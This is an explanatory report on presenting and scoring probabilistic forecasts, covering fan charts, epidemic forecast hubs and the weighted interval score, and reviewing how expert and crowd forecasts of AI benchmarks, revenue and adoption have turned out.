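By 1998, the Bank's staff had heard that some people wrongly thought the fan covered every possible outcome, and that some wrongly thought the central projection was the exact centre of the darkest band. *Uncertainty in macroeconomic policy making* describes a 2005 seminar where economists and weather forecasters compared their charts. One question was how to stop an audience from fixing on one or two features of a distribution and ignoring the rest.

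Hurricane maps provide some of the best-known evidence on how people read such charts. The US National Hurricane Center has traditionally drawn a cone around a storm's forecast track, sized to contain about two-thirds of the Center's recent forecast errors. In August 2004, many people in Florida were watching the central line of Hurricane Charley's forecast, which pointed towards Tampa, but the storm came ashore well to the south, still inside the cone.

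Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017) compared storm forecasts drawn as cones with forecasts drawn as sets of possible tracks. People who saw a cone tended to think that the storm would grow as the cone widened. People who saw separate tracks were less prone to this error, but they overrated the danger to a place that one of the tracks happened to cross. Similarly, on an AI chart, a single line rising to 60% of work hours might draw more attention than its one-in-fifty chance warrants. Showing several different samples in turn would help, because the striking line would move or vanish.

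When a chart of LEAP's forecasts shades the area between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the experts' medians, the band shows only how far the experts' best guesses differ. It can be mistaken for a fan chart because it starts narrow, near the latest reading, and widens towards 2030, when it runs from 9% to 30% of work hours. But it is not a 50% confidence interval for the outcome. The middle half of the pooled distribution for 2030 is wider, from 7.3% to 34.6%.

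The label "Half of the experts gave a median between these lines" solves most of this problem. FRI could also mark each expert's median as a dot and use shaded bands only for the pooled distribution. Few readers would mistake the dots for a range of outcomes, because dots look like individual opinions.

### Drawing a forecast on screen

Fan charts can also collect forecasts. LEAP's experts can drag points on a chart that continues the past series, and a surveyor could extend this to the whole fan. The expert would place her median at each date, drag the outer quantiles away from it, and then look at twenty sampled paths. If the paths zigzagged more than she thought plausible, she would move a slider to raise the correlation between dates until the paths looked right.

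The Bank's committee worked in a similar way, meeting once to settle assumptions, again to review the draft chart and a third time to adjust it. Members could send the chart back if it didn't match their view of the risks. Britton and colleagues thought this made the committee examine where its central view was most likely to be wrong. Bernanke's account 25 years later suggests that this benefit can fade when the draft chart starts from last quarter's settings. An expert updating a forecast on screen is also tempted to keep her previous bands, so a surveyor might hide them until she has drawn new ones.

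There is little evidence on whether drawing a path gives different answers from typing numbers. Goldstein and Rothschild (2014) studied a simpler task, in which people watched a series of numbers and then described their distribution. Those who built the distribution on screen by placing markers in bins were more accurate than those who stated quantiles and averages. However, the participants were describing numbers they had just seen, while AI experts have to forecast future values.

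Showing experts a chart may lower their forecasts. In experiments summarised by Timmers and Wagenaar, people underestimated growth much more when they saw graphs than when they saw numbers. Those experiments tested how past data are displayed, so the effect of entering a forecast by dragging a point could be larger or smaller.

FRI could measure both effects by randomly assigning experts to one of four forms, with or without the chart of past values and with typed or dragged answers. If the chart lowered the medians for indicators such as computing power but not those for work hours, exponential growth bias would be the likely cause.

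## What epidemic forecast hubs show about forecasting levels at several horizons

**Forecast hubs** are projects that collect and score epidemic forecasts. Dozens of teams in the United States have made these forecasts every week for years, giving quantiles of a measured quantity at several dates, as LEAP's experts do. The teams learn how accurate they were within a few weeks, whereas a two-year inflation forecast takes two years to check. The hubs offer one of the largest records of how level forecasts turn out.

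### How a hub works

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run an influenza forecasting challenge, FluSight, every season since 2013–14 except 2020–21, when, according to CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, there was little influenza to forecast. In April 2020, the agency and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. By May 2022, it held over 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. Teams from universities, government agencies and companies, along with a few individuals, could use any data and method.

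Kerr, Borchering and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse*, describe free software that nearly two dozen hubs use. A hub built with it works in rounds, usually weekly:

1. The organisers publish a file that defines the quantity, the places, the dates ahead and the form of the answer.
2. Each team submits one file per model, and software checks that it follows the format.
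3. The hub combines the forecasts into one, called the **ensemble**.
4. When the data arrive, analysts score every forecast against the same series.

For each place and date, a team gives 23 quantiles: 1%, 2.5%, every fifth percentile from 5% to 95%, 97.5% and 99%. For the 2024–25 influenza season, *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes* lists 53 regions and three horizons, so each model produces 3,657 numbers a week. A computer can do this easily, whereas LEAP asks people for forecasts and requests only nine numbers per indicator. The hubs chose quantiles over bins because no single set of bins suits both Vermont and California in the middle of an outbreak.

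The early COVID-19 hub asked for forecasts one to four weeks ahead and accepted them up to 20 weeks ahead. It told teams in advance that it would score them against death counts from Johns Hopkins University. FluSight now uses the influenza admissions that hospitals report to the federal government.

The hubs also enter a simple baseline model. Its median for every future week is last week's count, and its ranges come from the size of past week-to-week changes, applied in both directions. A team that can't beat this model has added nothing to the latest count. The hubs' ensemble takes the median of the teams' values at each quantile, so it is a form of quantile averaging, unlike the linear pool that FRI uses.

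### Scoring a set of quantiles

Both hubs use the **weighted interval score** (WIS), which Bracher, Ray and colleagues, in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, build up from a score for one interval. Let l and u be the ends of an interval that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, so α is 0.5 for a 50% interval and 0.1 for a 90% interval. If the outcome is y, the **interval score** is

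IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × max(l − y, 0) + (2/α) × max(y − u, 0).

The forecaster always pays for the width, u − l. She pays extra if the outcome falls below l, because she forecast too high, or above u, because she forecast too low. The extra charge per unit is 4 for a 50% interval and 20 for a 90% interval, since a miss should be rarer there. For a forecast with median m and K intervals,

WIS = [½|y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × ISₖ] / (K + ½).

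Lower scores are better. The hubs' 23 quantiles give a median and 11 intervals.

In an invented example, a team forecasts hospital admissions in one state. Its 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles are 60, 85, 100, 120 and 180. The table shows the forecast's score for two possible outcomes.

| Part of the forecast | Width | Penalty for forecasting too low, if the outcome is 150 | Penalty for forecasting too high, if the outcome is 70 |
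|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 100 | none | 0.5 × 50 = 25 | 0.5 × 30 = 15 |
| 50% interval, 85 to 120 | 0.25 × 35 = 8.75 | 0.25 × 4 × 30 = 30 | 0.25 × 4 × 15 = 15 |
| 90% interval, 60 to 180 | 0.05 × 120 = 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total divided by 2.5 | 5.9 | 22 | 12 |

The score is 5.9 + 22 = 27.9 admissions if the outcome is 150, and 17.9 if it is 70. A team that had written "100" for every quantile would have scored 50 and 30 respectively, the absolute difference between forecast and outcome.

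The WIS is the pinball loss in another form. Add the pinball losses for the two ends of one interval. If the outcome lies inside, the sum is

(α/2)(y − l) + (α/2)(u − y) = (α/2)(u − l),

and if it lies below l, the sum is

(1 − α/2)(l − y) + (α/2)(u − y) = (α/2)(u − l) + (l − y).

Both equal α/2 times the interval score, and the same holds when the outcome is above u. The median's pinball loss is ½|y − m|, so the square brackets in the WIS contain the sum of the pinball losses of all 2K + 1 quantiles. Dividing that sum by K + ½ gives twice the average loss. The expert whose quantiles for AI-assisted hours were 9%, 18% and 28% had a total pinball loss of 27.75 when the outcome was 40%, so her WIS is 27.75/1.5 = 18.5 percentage points.

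The WIS rewards quantiles that lie near the outcome, even when the forecast gave that outcome almost no probability. Bracher and colleagues compare a forecast that has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of about 31 with one that has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of about 27. If the outcome is 190, the second forecast gets the better (lower) WIS, 87.8 against 103.9, because its quantiles are closer. The first gets the better logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability assigned to the outcome, because its upper tail is fatter. Someone who consults a panel mainly about extreme outcomes might prefer the logarithmic score, but it requires a full distribution, not just a set of quantiles.

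### Seventy-nine weeks of COVID-19 deaths

Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 28 models on forecasts of weekly deaths from late April 2020 to late October 2021. Because teams skipped different weeks and places, the researchers adjusted each model's weighted interval score (WIS) for the difficulty of its forecasts and divided it by the baseline's. The ensemble's relative WIS was 0.61, or 39% less error than the baseline. Seventeen other models beat the baseline, and nine did no better than it.

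The ensemble scored only slightly better than the best single models, which scored 0.63 and 0.64. Its advantage was that nobody could have known in April 2020 which two models would do best. The ensemble ranked in the top half for more than three quarters of the outcomes it forecast and beat the baseline in every location, though it produced the single best forecast less often than any other model. Its ranges were also close to calibrated. Its 50% ranges contained 53% of outcomes and its 95% ranges contained 90%, while three models had 95% ranges that contained fewer than half.

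Errors grew with the horizon, but so did the models' usefulness.

| | One week ahead | Four weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline's average WIS | 35.8 | 70.1 |
| Lowest average WIS of any model | 24.9 | 39.9 |
| Number of models that beat the baseline | 11 | 19 |

The best score was 30% below the baseline's at one week and 43% below at four weeks. Repeating the last reading works well over a few days, and knowing how infections lead to deaths helps at longer horizons. Two teams forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, and their error at 20 weeks was 2.9 to 4 times their error at one week. Most of the increase came from forecasts that were too low, because the models hadn't allowed enough for a new wave.

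For most models, coverage (the share of outcomes inside the forecast ranges) hardly changed between one and four weeks ahead, because the ranges widened as the errors grew. At longer horizons, coverage stayed level or fell.

These averages obscure poor performance in the weeks when forecasts would have been most useful. The models forecast too few deaths as waves rose and too many as they fell. In some of the waves that Cramer and colleagues examined, such as those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% ranges contained fewer than 80% of outcomes. In Louisiana and Michigan they contained at least 95%, but only because they were very wide. The ensemble's four-week-ahead forecasts did worst in early December 2020, when 15 of 26 other models beat it.

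Hubs should not score models only on turning points. Cramer and colleagues point out that such a score favours models that always predict dramatic change. The trend continues in most weeks, and the score would not penalise their false alarms in those weeks. Judging AI forecasters only on surprises would have the same flaw.

### Influenza, 2022 to 2025

Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, found a narrower margin over the baseline. FluSight had just switched from forecasting doctor visits to forecasting hospital admissions, a series with little history. Only six of 23 models beat the baseline in 2021–22, and 12 of 18 did in 2022–23. The ensemble ranked second in the first season and fifth in the second, with relative scores of 0.82 and 0.77.

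| Share of outcomes inside the ensemble's 95% ranges | One week ahead | Four weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 89% | 83% |
| 2022–23 | 86% | 78% |

Admissions rose very early and fast in the autumn of 2022. In the worst week for each horizon, the ensemble's 95% ranges contained 29% of outcomes one week ahead and 15% four weeks ahead. Only one model, LUcompUncertLab-humanjudgment, kept its coverage above 80% from October to January. It apparently relied on people's judgment, given its name, but it submitted too few forecasts to enter the main comparison.

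Ensemble forecasts look better on average in more recent seasons. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) scored the influenza ensemble over three seasons to May 2025 in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*. The baseline's error was 1.35 to 1.78 times the ensemble's, and the ensemble's 95% ranges contained about 91% or 92% of outcomes in the last two seasons. But the ensemble isn't always the best forecast. In 2024–25 the best single influenza model had an average WIS of 128.6, compared with 140.8 for the ensemble, according to *season summary 2025* by Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University.

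Frutos and colleagues mainly tested whether giving more weight to teams that had done well in recent weeks would improve the ensemble. In every season at least one weighted ensemble beat the unweighted one, but it was a different one each time. A mean weighted by performance over the previous two weeks more than doubled the error of the national forecast in 2022–23, then cut it by 20% in 2024–25. They suggest keeping the unweighted median until one method consistently performs best. Each team had hundreds of scores, so a panel that has scored its AI experts on only a handful of outcomes has even less reason to expect stable weights.

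### People forecasting in the same format

The hubs' entrants are mostly computer models, whereas panels like LEAP consist of people. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022) compared the two in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*. For 21 weeks from October 2020, volunteers used a web page to forecast cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead, setting a median and a width for each forecast. The page converted each forecast into 23 quantiles, and Bosse and colleagues averaged these across volunteers and submitted the result to the German and Polish hub. Half of the targets had six forecasters or fewer.

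Two weeks ahead, the crowd's error was 0.89 times that of an ensemble of the hub's other models on cases and 1.26 times on deaths. Deaths follow cases after a delay that a model can calculate but people have to guess. New cases depend on what governments and the public are about to do, which people can learn about from the news. When German cases stopped rising in November 2020, every method forecast too many, but the crowd adjusted fastest. Its members may have known that the government had announced a partial lockdown on 2 November and tightened the rules for testing on 11 November.

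The crowd's ranges were far too narrow. Two weeks ahead, its 50% ranges contained 36% of case counts and its 90% ranges contained 55%. Four weeks ahead, they contained only 5% and 38%, because people barely widened their ranges for later dates. People had even made their ranges narrower than the page's default. The crowd still scored best on cases because its medians were good, so an analyst might have improved its forecasts further by widening the ranges.

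People also forecast too low while cases were growing, in October and again in December. Exponential growth bias would produce this error, but the hub's models made it too. A model that extended the latest exponential trend predicted the growth slightly better but badly overshot the peak, and its error on cases was 1.40 times the hub ensemble's. Not extrapolating the trend was often better in this setting.

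*Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up that tried to replicate the result with more people. The 13-week public tournament in the summer of 2021 attracted 90 participants, who could forecast levels directly or forecast a rate, the number of people each infected person goes on to infect. Software then converted the rate into cases and deaths. The table gives each crowd's error two weeks ahead, relative to the European hub's ensemble. Bosse and colleagues computed the WIS on both the counts and their logarithms.

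| | Cases | Cases, logarithms | Deaths | Deaths, logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct forecasts of levels | 1.03 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Forecasts of the rate | 1.20 | 0.93 | 2.10 | 1.98 |
| Both combined | 1.05 | 0.91 | 1.06 | 0.97 |

People forecast cases worse than the models when scored on ordinary counts, but better when scored on logarithms. Scores on ordinary counts depended mostly on the weeks around the July peak, when the crowd's higher forecasts overshot by more than the hub's. On the log scale, the weeks in June and July when the hub's lower forecasts had missed the rise counted just as much. An AI indicator that grows tenfold over a panel's lifetime would raise the same problem, since the final years would determine which forecasters scored best on the ordinary scale.

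The rate question worked about as well as the level question for cases and much worse for deaths. Participants could press a button to see how many cases their rate implied, but not how many deaths. This fits the earlier advice to show experts the level a rate implies, though it isn't a clean test because the software also assumed a fixed ratio of deaths to cases, which vaccination was probably changing.

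Twenty-one of the participants called themselves experts. Their 90% ranges contained the case count in ten of 13 weeks (77%), compared with seven (54%) for the other participants. On deaths, the non-experts did better on the logarithmic scale and the experts did better on the ordinary one. In both studies, most volunteers stopped after a single forecast, so the crowd in a typical week was a small, changing group that included the researchers.

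### What an AI panel can copy

The hubs' file format names a quantity, a place, a date and a quantile, so it could hold forecasts of the share of German firms that use AI as easily as forecasts of influenza admissions in Ohio. The WIS works for any set of quantiles, including LEAP's three.

A hub's open archive may be its most valuable part, because it lets outsiders test ideas that the organisers never had. Frutos and colleagues could rebuild three seasons of ensembles under six weighting rules because the hub had kept every forecast. Teams can also learn from regular public scores. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* describes a model that ranked 9th of 17 in its first FluSight season and was among the top models two seasons later.

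A "no change" baseline is reasonable for influenza, which rises and falls, but too easy to beat for an indicator that has grown every year. A panel could add a second baseline that continues the recent growth rate. Ranges based on past changes would also be unreliable, because a yearly series with five readings has only four changes. If the next change comes from the same process, it will be larger than all four about one time in five.

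Even the hubs have struggled to keep their measures stable. Reporting influenza admissions became mandatory for hospitals only in February 2022, which raised the counts in the middle of a season, and the requirement lapsed for a time in May 2024. The hubs handle revisions by specifying which version of the data they will score forecasts against. Mathis and colleagues scored the 2022–23 season on the figures as they stood on 13 June 2023. Revisions were mostly small, with 83% of updates that season changing a state's weekly figure by fewer than ten admissions. The revision that doubled the baseline for AI-assisted work hours was much larger, and setting a snapshot date doesn't make a series comparable over time if its survey question has changed.

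### How few rounds a yearly indicator gives

Cramer and colleagues had 79 weekly rounds, four horizons and 55 places, or about 17,000 outcomes for each model to forecast. Those outcomes are not independent, since a wave hits many states together, but they cover several waves. Suppose an AI panel forecasts one yearly indicator one to four years ahead, at the end of each year starting in 2026. By the end of 2031 it will have 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 14 scores, all based on the same five readings.

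Five outcomes are too few to show whether an expert's 95% ranges are too narrow. The chance that all five fall inside the ranges is 77% if she is calibrated and 33% if her ranges contain only 80% of outcomes.

Series that update more often give more scores, but the gain is smaller than it looks. The table counts one-year-ahead forecasts over the same five years.

| The series updates | Readings | One-year forecasts scored | One-year periods that don't overlap |
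|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Quarterly | 20 | 17 | 5 |
| Monthly | 60 | 49 | 5 |
| Every two weeks | 130 | 105 | 5 |

Frequent readings of an indicator mainly help evaluate short-horizon forecasts. A panel could score 130 forecasts made two weeks ahead, but the scores would be weak evidence of whether its members understand the next five years. Forecasts for many states or industries also add scores, but the same surprises affect them.

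Few AI indicators update as often as the hubs' targets. The closest match is the Census Bureau's share of firms using AI, which updates every two weeks, though the wording of its question has changed. The survey that measures the share of work hours spent using AI produced readings for consecutive quarters in 2026. Large listed companies report their capital spending every quarter but don't separate out AI. Labour force participation is reported monthly, but AI is only one of many influences on it. METR updates its measure of task length when it tests a new model, and the series for private investment in AI updates once a year.

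Influenza admissions can grow as much in the hubs' four-week horizon as AI indicators do in more than a year. Weekly admissions rose from about 1,000 before October 2022 to 26,600 in early December, nearly five doublings in little more than two months, or about two doublings every four weeks. At METR's trend since 2019, the length of task that AI systems can complete would take 13 months to double twice. The share of AI-assisted work hours would take between five and six years at the 28% annual growth that LEAP's median implies. A forecast of that share for 2030 therefore covers about as much growth as a four-week influenza forecast during a steep rise, when the ensemble's 95% ranges contained as few as 15% of outcomes.

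## How expert forecasts of AI indicators have turned out

People forecasting AI have only a handful of exercises to learn from, the first from 2021, while influenza teams have thousands of scored outcomes. Most of the AI questions that have resolved concern benchmarks, the standard sets of problems on which developers compare AI systems. New benchmark scores appear every few weeks, while figures on money, adoption and public opinion appear slowly, so there is much more evidence about how well people forecast benchmark scores than about how well they forecast AI's effects.

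### MATH and MMLU, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and his group at Berkeley launched a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. The 60 to 70 entrants gave probability distributions for the best score that any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which contains competition problems, and MMLU, which contains multiple-choice exams from school to professional level. The other two test whether a system can recognize actions in videos and classify images that someone has altered to fool it.

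| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome | Position in the 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | Above it |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | Above it |
| Videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | Inside |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | Inside |

The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest began, and the forecasters did not expect it to pass 50% until 2025. It passed 50% in less than a year, on the day the first questions closed, so the forecast would have looked much better if the deadline had been one day earlier.

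The contest itself may have caused some of the error. Prizes averaged about $80 per person for each benchmark, spread over four years, and the platform limited how wide some forecast distributions could be. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, about $2,500 to forecast MATH using software without such limits. The 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

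*AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) scores the next round, for which Steinhardt had registered his own forecasts in July 2022. The MATH outcome for June 2023, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU outcome fell at the 66th. Metaculus forecasts were similar but slightly higher. Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month. The MATH outcome fell within their range, but the MMLU outcome was again far above it. At one point their median MMLU forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two published advances would already give 74.2%.

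Sarma and colleagues say this experiment showed that AI experts and superforecasters both systematically underestimated progress, with outcomes in the far right tail of their forecasts. That description fits the first year better than the second, when Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd did well, though this is based on only two outcomes.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and domain experts. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved. Four of these concerned AI. Three were about the benchmarks MATH, MMLU, and QuALITY (a reading test), and the fourth was about the first gold medal for an AI system at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which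 came in July 2025.

| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

An 80% range leaves a 10% chance of a result above its upper limit. So if the table gives the chance forecasters assigned to AI systems doing at least as well as they did, three of the four outcomes were above the superforecasters' 80% ranges and one was above the experts'.

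Steinhardt's follow-up suggests one reason for the difference. The MATH score of 50.3% came from Google's Minerva model, released on 30 June 2022, close to the deadline for the tournament's first-stage forecasts. In that stage, the superforecasters' 95% quantile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%. The experts may have heard about Minerva in time, which would have given them better information but not necessarily better judgment.

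The tournament's forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies outside AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million tonnes.

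### The survey on AI in 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, analysed the answers of 421 people. Most had some AI experience, usually five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, much sooner than the researchers in ESPAI did. The table gives the median forecasts and shows how often people's 80% ranges contained the outcome.

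| Indicator | Value shown to forecasters | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges containing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
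| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 0.38% to 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the organisers say respondents' forecasts were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public salience. Epoch AI agrees, except on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. Some respondents had assumed that companies would avoid publicising high scores on it.

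The ranges were surprisingly good. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the 684 ranges contained the outcome, almost exactly the 80% that calibration requires. For revenue and public concern together, 65% did. In the experiments on general knowledge, by contrast, single 80% ranges contained the answer 39% of the time. However, giving a range was optional. Only about a third of respondents gave a valid one, and they may have been the more careful forecasters. Epoch AI also revised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% after publishing its analysis, and the hit rate for that benchmark may still reflect the earlier figure.

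Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its ratings of its models' dangerous capabilities. The median estimate was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose. A fourth question, on persuasion, became void when OpenAI dropped the category.

### LEAP's first results

The median expert in LEAP's fourth survey, which closed on 20 December 2025, expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 33% forecast for 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Because the question counts the best score so far, the 2026 outcome can only be 33% or higher.

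The size of this miss is uncertain because the test has only fifteen problems, of which the best model solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about 5% of the time. But the forecast question counts only the best score among many models. If ten independent models each had a 14% success rate, at least one would solve five or more about 39% of the time. A reader commented on FRI's post that the four leading models had already solved partly different problems, three in total. GPT-5.2 raised that total to five. The share of problems solved by at least one model therefore rose from 20% to 33%, while the best single score rose from 7% to 33%.

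The forecasts of task length may also prove too low. The median forecasts for the longest task that a model would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the record reached 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, which is already above the public's median. If the record then doubled every 196 days, the slowest trend METR has fitted, it would reach about 7 hours by the end of December. But records rise in jumps, so a projection that starts from a new record will tend to be too high. METR's current tasks may also be too short to measure such lengths well.

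LEAP's median expert expected the score on FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3 to rise from 19% to 75% by the end of 2030. Members of the public expected 50%, and 23% of experts expected at least 90%, according to Murphy and colleagues. The best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the harder Tier 4, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). The model would very likely also pass 75% on Tiers 1 to 3, which would mean the experts' median forecast for 2030 was reached about four years early.

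LEAP also asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 60% by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI made a claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which are the subject of one of the problems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026). The claim could settle LEAP's question only if mathematicians accepted it as a solution.

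Many newer forecasts will take longer to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports LEAP's ninth survey, from May and June, in which experts and superforecasters thought a major AI-driven harm event more likely than not by 2050. The AI Futures Project's survey closed in January, and its questions cover all of 2026.

### How often forecasts missed, and on which side

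In thirteen of fifteen group forecasts of AI test results, the outcome was above the median forecast. The fifteen are those where the outcome is known to be above or below the median: five from Hypermind, four from the 2022 tournament, five from the survey on 2025 and one from LEAP. If each outcome were equally likely to fall on either side, thirteen or more would be above the median about 0.4% of the time.

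That calculation overstates the evidence, because five of the fifteen concern MATH or MMLU, and the same rapid improvement in language models lifted most of the others. The misses have also been smaller in some later exercises. In the 2025 survey, two of the outcomes above the median, on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, barely exceeded it.

Outcomes outside the stated ranges were even more lopsided. Three of the six outcomes in Hypermind's first two rounds were above its forecasters' ranges, and none was below. The tournament misses counted earlier were also all outcomes above the ranges. In the 2025 survey, outcomes fell outside 204 of the 906 ranges given by individual respondents, or 23%, compared with the 20% expected from well-calibrated forecasters. Judging by the medians, most of the ranges that missed were too low for revenue and too high for public concern.

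The kinds of indicator differ more clearly when we express the forecast change as a share of the actual change. In the 2025 survey, the median respondent forecast 94% of the actual change on RE-Bench, 127% on SWE-bench Verified, 57% on Cybench, 74% on OSWorld and 98% on FrontierMath, and 44% of the actual change in revenue. For public concern, the median forecast change was more than six times the actual one.

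Public concern is a special case because the starting figure was only 0.4%, or four people in a poll of 1,000. Epoch AI suspects that forecasters chose round numbers such as 1% or 2% without much thought, and even 1% would be more than double the starting figure. One such question isn't enough to tell whether AI forecasters generally overestimate how much the public will notice AI.

The evidence on spending and revenue is more consistent. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* uses the 2022 tournament's forecasts of spending on the largest training runs. Superforecasters' forecasts implied growth of 6.4% to 11% a year and experts' implied 5.7% to 19.5%, while Epoch AI estimated 34% to 91.4%. Over eight years, growth of 11% a year multiplies spending by 2.3, and 34% multiplies it by 10. Epoch AI's figures are estimates for a model, not outcomes, but revenue in 2025 did exceed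 forecasts.

Adoption has had the fewest surprises so far, since LEAP's forecast path for work hours was close to the August 2026 reading and firms forecast their own short-term use well. AI companies' revenue can grow much faster than their number of users if existing users pay more, so an accurate forecast of one is little evidence that a forecast of the other will be accurate.

### Experts, superforecasters and trend lines

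Domain experts did better than superforecasters on AI questions in the 2022 tournament, and Steinhardt also ranked the experts higher. Across all 38 resolved questions, however, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The gap between superforecasters and experts on AI may be narrowing. When FRI repeated a question on AI's importance by 2040, using a scale on which credit cards are at level 7 and electricity is at level 8, superforecasters raised their mean from 7.50 to 7.89 and experts from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters' median year for a model to complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time was 2028, two years earlier than the experts' median. These are changes of opinion that nobody can score yet.

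Individual participants in the 2022 tournament were no more accurate than two mechanical rules, one that repeated the latest value and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median across participants improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that the median beat the latest-value rule but not the trend rule. FRI explains that many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that barely changed.

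That result does not hold for AI benchmarks. Repeating the latest value would have been a very poor forecast for MATH, and in 2021 there was hardly any trend to extend. Revenue in 2025 was a better test of extending trends, because forecasters had several years of growth data. Many extrapolated growth of two to three times a year, but revenue grew about 4.8 times.

Accuracy on benchmarks doesn't show whose views on larger questions about AI are right. The AI Futures Project observes that respondents' benchmark forecasts were about right and their median date for HLMI was 2030, which "would naively indicate" that the world is roughly on track for that date. But respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate on the benchmarks than those who expected it later (mean scores of −0.014 and +0.059, a difference well within chance). FRI likewise found no link in its tournament between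 short-run accuracy and views on extinction risk.

### Why forecasts were too low

Overprecision can explain why outcomes fall outside the ranges, but not why nearly all of them fall on the same side. Overprecision was probably part of the problem in the early rounds. A participant who commented on Steinhardt's follow-up recalled that Hypermind had capped the width of distributions, which would have narrowed the ranges whatever people believed. In the 2025 survey, the ranges for benchmarks were about the right width, but the medians for Cybench and OSWorld were still well below the outcomes.

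Exponential growth bias is consistent with the forecasts being too low, but it fits the details less well. Most benchmark scores are percentages with a ceiling, so they can't keep growing exponentially. The tournament's forecasters also overestimated carbon capture, whose growth they would have underestimated if the bias were the main influence on them. The 2025 revenue forecasts looked only a year ahead, so a respondent who expected revenue to triple had just one multiplication to do, and the error was in the expected growth rate rather than the arithmetic. The tournament's low spending forecasts are more ambiguous, because the bias alone could produce a low growth rate when participants forecast dollar levels for distant years.

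Outdated baselines made the forecasts measurably less accurate. Respondents saw a revenue figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure shown. If respondents had applied the same multiple to the correct figure, the median forecast would have been $21.8 billion, and the outcome would have been 1.4 times the forecast instead of 1.9 times. On that assumption, the old baseline accounts for roughly half of the miss, measured as a ratio.

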